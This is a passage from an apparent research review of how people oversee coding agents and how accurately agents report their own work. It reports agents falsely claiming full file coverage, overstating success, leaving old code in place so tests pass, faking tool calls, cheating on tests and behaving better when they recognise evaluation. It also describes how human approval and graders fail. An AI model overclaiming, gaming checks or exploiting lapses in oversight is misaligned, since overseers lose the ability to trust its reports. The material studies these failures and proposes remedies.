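Yu, Jia and colleagues give three possible explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust. They may have approved requests to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become used to approving after many requests caused no trouble, and so inspected each one less.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit is a better explanation for the rise in approvals than well-founded trust, because reviewers also left fewer comments. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many problems there are to comment on, as well as on the reviewer's effort. Suppose a reviewer reads every change with the same care, writes two comments on each one that needs work and approves the rest without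 comment. If the share that needs work falls from 50% to 40%, approvals rise from 50% to 60% and comments fall from 1.0 to 0.8 per review. That is close to the fall they found, even though the reviewer's effort is unchanged.

Only a measure of the code's quality could show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. For example, perhaps 30 of every 100 early requests deserved approval and reviewers approved exactly those. If 37 of every 100 later requests deserved approval, approving 37 was right. If only 30 still did, at least seven of the 37 approvals were wrong, or nearly one in five. GitHub's records would look the same in both cases. Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of quality and that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved.

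Even with a quality measure, researchers could not separate the effects of workload and habit without knowing how many requests each person faced and whether the same person approved fewer bad changes in quieter weeks. Yu, Jia and colleagues found almost no relationship between waiting time and approval (an average correlation of 0.08), but waiting time is a poor measure of workload. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it isn't evidence of either inflated trust or exhausted attention.

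One of its recommendations is that when a reviewer has approved a long run of changes, a second person should inspect some of them. This would help supply the missing measure, which is how many of those approvals were mistakes.

#### What the comments contain

If reviewers were working without real attention, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in September in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, using 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked a question or suggested an action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. About 73% of comments in the first tenth contained a question, a suggested action or a piece of code, compared with about 71% in the last tenth.

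Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as specific as before and still averaged about 17 or 18 words. This suggests that reviewers were not keeping up appearances with empty remarks. The comments can't rule out that they were reviewing out of habit, because a reviewer who misses a problem writes no comment for researchers to analyse.

Yu, Liu and Zhang did find a change when they used a language model that places comments with similar meanings close together. Each person's later comments lay further from their earlier ones than a random shuffle of their comments would produce. But the comments shifted in different directions for different people, and a shift could also occur because a reviewer started working on another part of a project. A program trained on this information to recognise later comments scored 0.74, while always guessing "later" scored 0.71, so it would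 be of little use as a warning system.

The follow-up also found the rise in approvals, but it used the same 11,429 reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. Both papers' data end in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### Automatic approval and interruption

People can review a coding agent's finished work in a pull request, and they can also supervise each action as it happens. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could instead turn on automatic approval and step in only when they wanted to.

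Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

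Anthropic argues that experienced users are changing how they oversee agents, although the first figure alone seems to show them giving up oversight. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and stop it. The reasons for interrupting offer some support for this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

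However, the rise in interruptions does not show that oversight is as good as before. With automatic approval, users must interrupt the agent to stop a bad command that they would previously have refused when asked, so they could interrupt more often yet stop fewer bad actions overall. The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These people may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

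Within Anthropic, the agent's success on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Those employees had good reason to trust the agent more. The figures on automatic approval are best read as a sign of growing trust, but they don't show that the trust was excessive.

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls by its customers' agents on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on complex ones. It suggests one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore stop approving each step on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

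#### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could be reasonable, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who were told it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

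This is the most direct evidence that oversight gets worse as the number of decisions grows. The dangerous command was just as dangerous late in a session, so the agent improving cannot explain the drop, as it might for the GitHub reviewers. But volume was not the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also does not report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If the placement was not random, some of the drop may come from differences between people, since a tester who approves without reading will get through 50 requests sooner. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change it wanted to make. Since August, a second AI system has checked the agent's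 actions by default for most individual subscribers. In the test, that system blocked 89% of the same commands.

The drop could come from tiredness or from growing confidence. Fifty harmless requests in a row are some reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* favours tiredness, since it attributes approval fatigue to clicking "approve" so often. Users' responses to plans fit this explanation. They reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its single actions, and people who trusted the agent too much in general would presumably accept its plans as well. Still, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and other tools see fewer rejections. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a system called HULA, where engineers approved 82% of the plans.

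A short run of good work by an agent may also be enough to make people review it less carefully. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But one additional task was too little work to exhaust anyone, so renewed trust is a more likely cause than fatigue.

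With automatic approval, developers also spend less time approving commands, while their colleagues have more finished changes to review. According to Anthropic, among business customers that adopted the new automatic mode, developers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests.

### How developers describe their own checking

Records of approvals and comments do not include people's reasons, so researchers have also asked people directly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. Most of the survey's questions about permissions went to 107 of the 115.

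Interviews like these can reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to measure, and why people take them. They cannot establish how common a shortcut is among developers in general or how many errors it lets through. People may also not know when their checking fails. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands were different people, but their results are a reason not to rely on such answers alone.

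#### Substitutes for checking the work

Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged an agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it and produced a good result. One said of the agent's other activity, "I don't care what it does in between." The assumption is often wrong. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents frequently departed from the plans they had been given.

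Others relied on the code passing its tests. This is a better substitute because tests check the code itself, not the agent's intentions, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Several developers recognised this, and one said people would have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them before they could stop reading the code.

Developers also deferred to agents when they knew too little to judge the code. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer read all the lines and thought they "looked legit", but also said, "I'm not a judge of Go". More time would not have helped much, because the developer lacked knowledge of the language.

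Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident if their reports agreed. Agreement justifies more confidence when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a certain kind of defect 20% of the time. Both will overlook it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always fail on the same cases. Sun and colleagues found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so two similar agents will probably both overlook the defect much more than 4% of the time.

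These are the clearest signs of inflated trust in the interviews, because the developers were satisfied with weak evidence that the work was right. A good record seems to have a similar effect. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 32% of respondents said they oversee an agent less closely once it has worked reliably. This may be sensible, and is inflated trust only if they relax oversight more than the record justifies.

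#### Too much to read

Many people had a different reason for checking less. In the same survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip an agent's displayed reasoning because they lack time, are tired or have too much information. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described releasing it after one test without reading anything. Another said of permission requests, "There's no way that I can actually go through all". These people had run out of attention, and did not say that the work was good enough to leave unchecked. They might have checked more with a lighter load.

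In the survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. The reason could be trust, tiredness or habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as proof of what the user wants. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals would then approve the same actions without asking.

People may skim an agent's plans, even though plans were supposed to reduce how much people had to read. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the finished code or could undo the change. One of the ten spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

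Reviewers can reasonably skim an agent's plan if someone will read the code later. This becomes dangerous when the colleague reviewing the code also skims it because someone approved the plan, since then nobody has carefully checked either the plan or the code.

Developers also found it hard to review code they had not written. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that each correction made this harder, because the agent might change something else at the same time and the developer felt obliged to read everything again. Some still reviewed the code when the stakes were high. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. The same group of developers let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

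#### Long runs as a sign of trouble

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts, and none of them involves trusting an agent because it has done a lot. Three of their interviewees instead took an unusually long run or conversation as a hint that the agent had gone wrong. One had noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent "starts doing random things". This matches the records from coding benchmarks, where an agent's failed runs are usually longer than its successful ones.

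These developers were experienced, used agents every week, and mostly gave them small tasks, for which a long run is unusual. They had also seen enough runs to know what a normal one looks like. Someone who delegates a month's research to an agent for the first time lacks that experience and may find it harder to tell a thorough run from one that has gone wrong.

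## How accurately agents report their own work

Developers who skim an agent's plan, permission requests and code may still read the message it writes at the end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this work report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. Another agent that continues the task in a new session may also rely on it. A count of tool calls is at least based on actions the agent took, but an agent can also report actions it never took.

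### Testing whether agents read the files

Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench to measure how often this happens. The payments review in which an agent falsely claimed to have read 221 files came from this test. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
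|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | Someone has disabled a fraud alarm's response |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | The service authorises only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup has been failing unnoticed |

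The test had four steps.

1. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.
2. A program searched the results of each agent's tool calls for lines that appeared in only one file. It counted a file as opened if at least one such line had reached the agent or a subagent (another agent to which it had delegated part of the work).
3. If any file remained unopened, an LLM judge compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. It decided whether the agent had claimed to have read everything, admitted the gap or left it out.
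4. A second judge checked which planted defects the agent had reported.

Smyth and colleagues count a file as opened even if the agent saw only one line of it in a keyword search. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw something from all 240 proofs but only 57% of their lines. It said it had read all 240, and the researchers counted the review as complete. In 17.8% of the reviews counted as complete, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

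The agents had room to read everything, since the largest task filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) among the eight proprietary models. Smyth and colleagues had the judge that classified the reports assess each incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap.

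### False claims, silence and admissions

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
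| Agent left out the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

A claim of full coverage was therefore weak evidence that an agent had opened every file. Even if all 366 complete reviews had included such a claim, only 47% of the 775 claims would have been true. An overseer who knew that 32% of reviews were complete could, on reading the claim, raise the estimated probability that a review was complete from 32% to at most 47%. The likelihood ratio is at most 1.9, less than half the ratio of 4 in the earlier example of informative volume.

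Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs "in full" after opening only one of them.

An agent can also mislead with accurate figures. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but a program can list and compile files without showing the agent their contents, and the agent had opened only 136 of the modules. A reader could easily think it had reviewed all 221.

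Models differed in whether they falsely claimed full coverage or just didn't mention the gap. Of Grok-4.6's 82 incomplete reviews, eight falsely claimed full coverage and another 54 left out the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the other 25. Counting only explicit claims would make Grok look much more honest, although 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% of Opus 5's.

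#### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, probably because they had not seen the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others.

Agents missed the most defects in the reviews where they admitted a gap, but they did not mislead the reader about how much they had checked. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs. It found two of the three faulty proofs, and a mathematician reading the review would know where to look for others.

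Many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were generally harder to find, so the 76.8% does not show that honest agents are less competent. The uneven mix of tasks could also affect the comparison between 58.2% and 32.4%, so the factor of 1.8 is only a rough estimate of the difference on any one task.

An agent can open a file without checking it, so a record of opened files cannot reveal when an agent overstates how carefully it checked. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off on. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and said every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

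### What happens when agents must delegate

No experiment on overseers has varied how much an agent does while keeping the result the same. Smyth and colleagues varied how much agents did, but they measured the agents' work and reports, not people's trust in them. They ran six Claude and GPT models on the five tasks, telling the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in 600 runs and to do everything itself in another 600.

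| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with an unopened file | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

More activity did lead to better work here: when agents had to delegate, they read more of the material and found more defects. This is consistent with the coding records in which failed runs were longer, because those agents often spent extra steps reopening files or repairing their own mistakes, while the subagents here read lines that would otherwise have gone unread.

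The reports were no more honest about the remaining gaps when the models used subagents. Among the Claude models' incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from about 65% without subagents to 88% with them. For the GPT models, it rose from about 95% to 98%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

The rise does not necessarily mean that delegation made the Claude models less honest, because delegation also changed which reviews were incomplete. If 60 of 100 reviews are incomplete and the agents disclose this in 15 of them, 75% of the incomplete reviews are misleading. If delegation then allows the agents to complete exactly those 15, all 45 remaining incomplete reviews are misleading, even though no agent has become less honest. This could happen if agents that plan to read only a sample usually say so, and no longer need to sample once they can delegate some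 of the reading.

Another possible reason is that the main agent does not know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An agent that does this may pass on a false claim without having any information that contradicts it. The reader is misled either way, but in this case developers would have to improve how agents check one another's work.

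Requiring delegation was still the better choice for a principal in this test, because misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 and the agents found more defects. But agents who delegated were less likely to admit that a review was incomplete. They did so in 12 reviews, compared with 66 when agents worked alone.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to require thorough reading, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Their rates of overclaiming therefore do not apply to agents' work in general.

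Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They chose 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support, so an unfaithful claim may still be true.

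The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not settle some claims from the surviving records and may have missed some unfaithful ones.

A long report can be more likely than a short one to contain an unfaithful claim, even if the agent is just as careful with each claim. If each claim had a 5% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, a report with five claims would have a 23% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim, and a report with 20 would have a 64% chance.

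Unfaithful claims were concentrated in some of the reports. Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. If these had been spread at random, around 70% of reports would have contained at least one, nearly twice the actual share. Some reports probably make many more claims than others, which could explain part of the gap, but the clustering still gives an overseer who finds one unfaithful claim a good reason to look for more.

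#### The kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample, made up of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims, some in more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
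| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older one |

Overstated success took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent had left part of the job undone. In 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle. For example, one agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to expect all the serious findings, but the search page still requested only 100. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real system and assured the user that it would start without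 hanging, but it hung when the user tried it right afterward.

Most of these agents had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so an overseer who checked the amount of activity would have found nothing wrong. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. In one of those 13, an agent said it had added an explanatory note to the screen in seven places, but in one place it had only added code that would make the note possible.

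#### How the two samples differ

The random sample shows how often reports contain unfaithful claims. The disputed sample includes only unfaithful claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so its finding that 69% overstate success can't be applied to the unfaithful claims in ordinary reports. Suppose agents make 100 claims that overstate success and 100 that misreport observations. If users successfully challenge 60 of the first kind and 20 of the second, 75% of the disputed claims will overstate success, even though the two kinds are equally common.

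This selection could also explain why claims about actions that never happened are common in OverclaimBench and rare in the disputed sample. A user who restarts a server soon discovers that a promised repair has failed, but a user whose agent skipped 46 files may never notice and so have no reason to object.

Both samples come from public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions. These developers were early adopters, and sessions they abandoned may be missing from the logs. The results could differ at a company that reviews code more strictly.

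#### What a disputed report costs

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median 3), 35 more tool calls by the agent (median 19), and 12.7 minutes of recorded time (median 5.6). A few long cases raise the averages. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and actions, but not the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

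Some of an agent's activity goes into correcting its own earlier false reports. After one such report, the agent had to find the right copy of the project, send the changes there and confirm that they had arrived. If someone counted these extra tool calls as productive work, the agent would look busier and more competent because of its false report.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Yang and colleagues note that failing software can annoy people whatever the agent says about it, so the false reports may not account for the whole difference. These effects also apply only to disputed claims. A false claim that nobody notices requires no extra messages at the time but may cause more trouble later.

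### Why agents might overclaim

No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations proposed so far, most of which concern training, are hypotheses. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that left large tasks unfinished and presented them as complete. Their reports often contained long lists of what they had done, which were not very informative but strongly implied that the agent had done what Greenblatt asked. This is the closest description in this literature of an agent using activity volume to look competent.

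In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The tests passed because they still tested the old code. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. For example, suppose an agent scores 1 if the grader believes it has finished, 0.6 if it admits the job is only partly done, and 0 if the grader catches it making a false claim. If the grader catches a fraction *d* of false claims, they score 1 − *d* on average, which is more than the agent would get for admitting the job is unfinished whenever *d* is below 40%. A grader that reads only the final report will probably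 catch far fewer than that, because the evidence is in the trace. Such overclaiming would be a case of deceptive inflation, which Lang and colleagues predicted for evaluators who see only part of an agent's work.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has given a similar account of its o3 model, attributing the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. When OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-5, it included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models that followed still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Whether the training had any effect is unknown, since nobody tested the same models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping part of a long but feasible task.

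Agents may also tamper with the evidence of their work. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their traces, which supports the idea that agents adapt to what they believe a grader will see. A trace is therefore reliable evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

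Another hypothesis is that training never rewarded overclaiming because it never came up. If training tasks were short enough for agents to finish, every claim of completion would have been true, and an agent that had learned to finish its work would have received the same rewards as one that had learned only to say it had finished. The two would behave differently only later, on tasks long enough for an agent to skip something. If this hypothesis is right, developers would need to include such tasks in training, whereas under Greenblatt's they would need graders that can recognise unfinished work. Both changes might be necessary, since long tasks would not help if the grader still accepted every report as true.

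A less troubling explanation is that agents lose track of what they have done. Greenblatt's experience weakens this explanation somewhat, because the agents typically admitted that a task was incomplete as soon as he asked whether they had followed all the instructions. They apparently had the information, although the question may have prompted them to check something they had not considered. If poor memory were the main problem, more capable models might also be more honest about incomplete reviews. The delegation experiment gave no sign of this within model families, but it compared only three models in each.

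Agents may also stop early for reasons unrelated to how graders judge their reports. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6, which has a larger context window, left tasks badly incomplete less often. A limited context window could explain why an agent leaves work undone, but the agent could still report that the work is unfinished.

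Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from his own use of these two models on unusually difficult tasks. He believes the problem is less common when someone works closely with an agent on typical programming. His observations suggest possible causes of the behaviour but cannot establish how often it occurs.

### Honesty rates for newer models

Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. Some results already suggest large improvements. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which models described a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

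Fable 5 did much worse on OverclaimBench, where 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%) were misleading. The tasks may explain the difference, because a failing test gives the model an error message to report, while an unopened file leaves no such evidence. A model could therefore be honest about failures it has seen but unreliable about work it has skipped, so a low rate of dishonest summaries in a system card does not show that an agent's claims about coverage are reliable.

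*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's account of 886 sessions between Mythos 5 and Anthropic staff, in which the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Following such instructions differs from overclaiming unprompted, so this finding does not show whether work reports became less accurate. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

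Early tests of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the flagged runs, the numbers in Fable 5.2's description of its solution differed from those in its code, which changed what the solution did. These runs looked like grading errors at first because the solutions it described were acceptable. After a couple of days' research, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still advises developers on what to do when the model ends its turn before the work is done.

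Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. On one of peralice's tasks, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found signs that awareness of being tested had affected a choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model more honest, the model's reports of its work would be less accurate in ordinary use than in tests.

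## Ways of reporting agent work honestly, and how they have tested

An overseer who doubts an agent's account of its work can ask for a different kind of report, have someone or something check the account, or limit how much work the agent submits at once. Developers can also change what training rewards. Researchers have proposed remedies of each kind, but few have tested whether overseers who use them accept bad work less often.

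### Reports that replace activity with results

A useful work report states the result, what the agent left undone, what it assumed and what evidence supports each claim. The following invented report, on a payments service like the one in the opening example, mostly lists activity instead:

> I did a comprehensive review of the payments service. I examined all 221 modules, made 340 tool calls, ran 612 tests and traced the main payment flows from end to end. I found three issues and documented each in detail. The service is in good shape and can ship once they are fixed.

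Suppose the agent had opened 175 of the files. It could have written this:

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Result | Do not ship yet. I found three defects. The most serious is that the service authorises only the first account in a batch. I have fixed that one, and the other two are still open. |
| Not done | I did not open 46 of the 221 files, including all the code for account statements. I did not test refunds. |
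| Assumptions | I assumed that all payments are in dollars, because the test data contain no other currency. |
| Evidence | A new test with two accounts in a batch failed before my fix and passes now. The log is attached. For the two open defects, I give the file, the line and an input that triggers the fault. |

The new version leaves out the tool calls and the 612 tests because neither number helps anyone decide whether to ship. It keeps the file count because it shows how much is missing. The reader now knows that nobody has checked the account statements, though the agent still doesn't know of any defect in them.

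Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success include the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. One agent in their study reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. That line confirmed that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error. A reader who saw the line beside the claim could have noticed that it was insufficient evidence. Another agent said that its fix was "already on that PR", but the developers had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

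But the format cannot make an agent honest. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that openJiuwen, an agent running the model Kimi K3, had failed. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and in every report it said it had verified all the requirements. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside the work it was delivering, such as a fault in its own test. The agent did not know how the benchmark would judge success, so it had to devise its own checks, which it then cited as evidence.

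Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to claim very little. If an agent says it added a note in seven places and one is missing, a good correction identifies the missing note and keeps the claim about the other six, while an overcautious one withdraws the whole claim. The researchers suggest testing graders with an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work. A grader should give the work the same score each time and change only the score for the report.

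Nobody has shown that reports in this form lead to better decisions. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, in which a display of requirements and assumptions did not help people catch more wrong answers.

### Linking claims to the trace

A reader can check a claim more easily if the report links it to the relevant part of the trace. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that builds these links. The prototype runs alongside OpenAI's Codex and works in three steps.

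1. An ordinary program copies the session's transcript and divides it into records of messages, tool calls and results, without interpreting them.
2. A second agent groups related records into units of work, such as a command and its output. It also identifies the files, tables and plots that the first agent used or produced.
3. The second agent groups these units into phases, such as inspection or validation, and adds labelled links. A link can mean, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change or that a result supports a claim.

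LEDGER uses the session's records, so the first agent does not have to report on itself. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final message, follow the links to the supporting test or file, and open the original record.

The evaluation consists of two worked examples. In one, an agent analysed hourly air pollution measurements. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing, and LEDGER linked that failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the plot behind the final claim. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the function passed its first tests, the agent checked how similar functions handled missing points in the network, then added a safeguard and another test. Its final message reported one passing run, while LEDGER showed which test covered which behaviour.

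These examples show that the tool can connect claims to evidence in realistic sessions. Kim and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without it, plant errors for them to find, or measure how many links were wrong. They acknowledge that the second agent's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so they keep the original records visible. A wrong link could reassure a reviewer just as a green tick based on the agent's own account could. Kim and colleagues propose replacing inferred links, where possible, with direct logs of which files an agent read and which tests it ran.

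*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a similar system, which checks written claims against cited evidence, on 2,335 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The system sent back to their writers 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence (89%), along with 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%). If a work report contained 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones, a system with these rates would return about six of the supported claims and usually both unsupported ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. None of the tested claims came from agents' reports, so the rates could be quite different there.

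### Checking reports with another model

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which automatically checks coding agents' reports against their traces. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims, compare each with the trace and give a verdict with evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of unfaithful claims the researchers had found in disputed reports.

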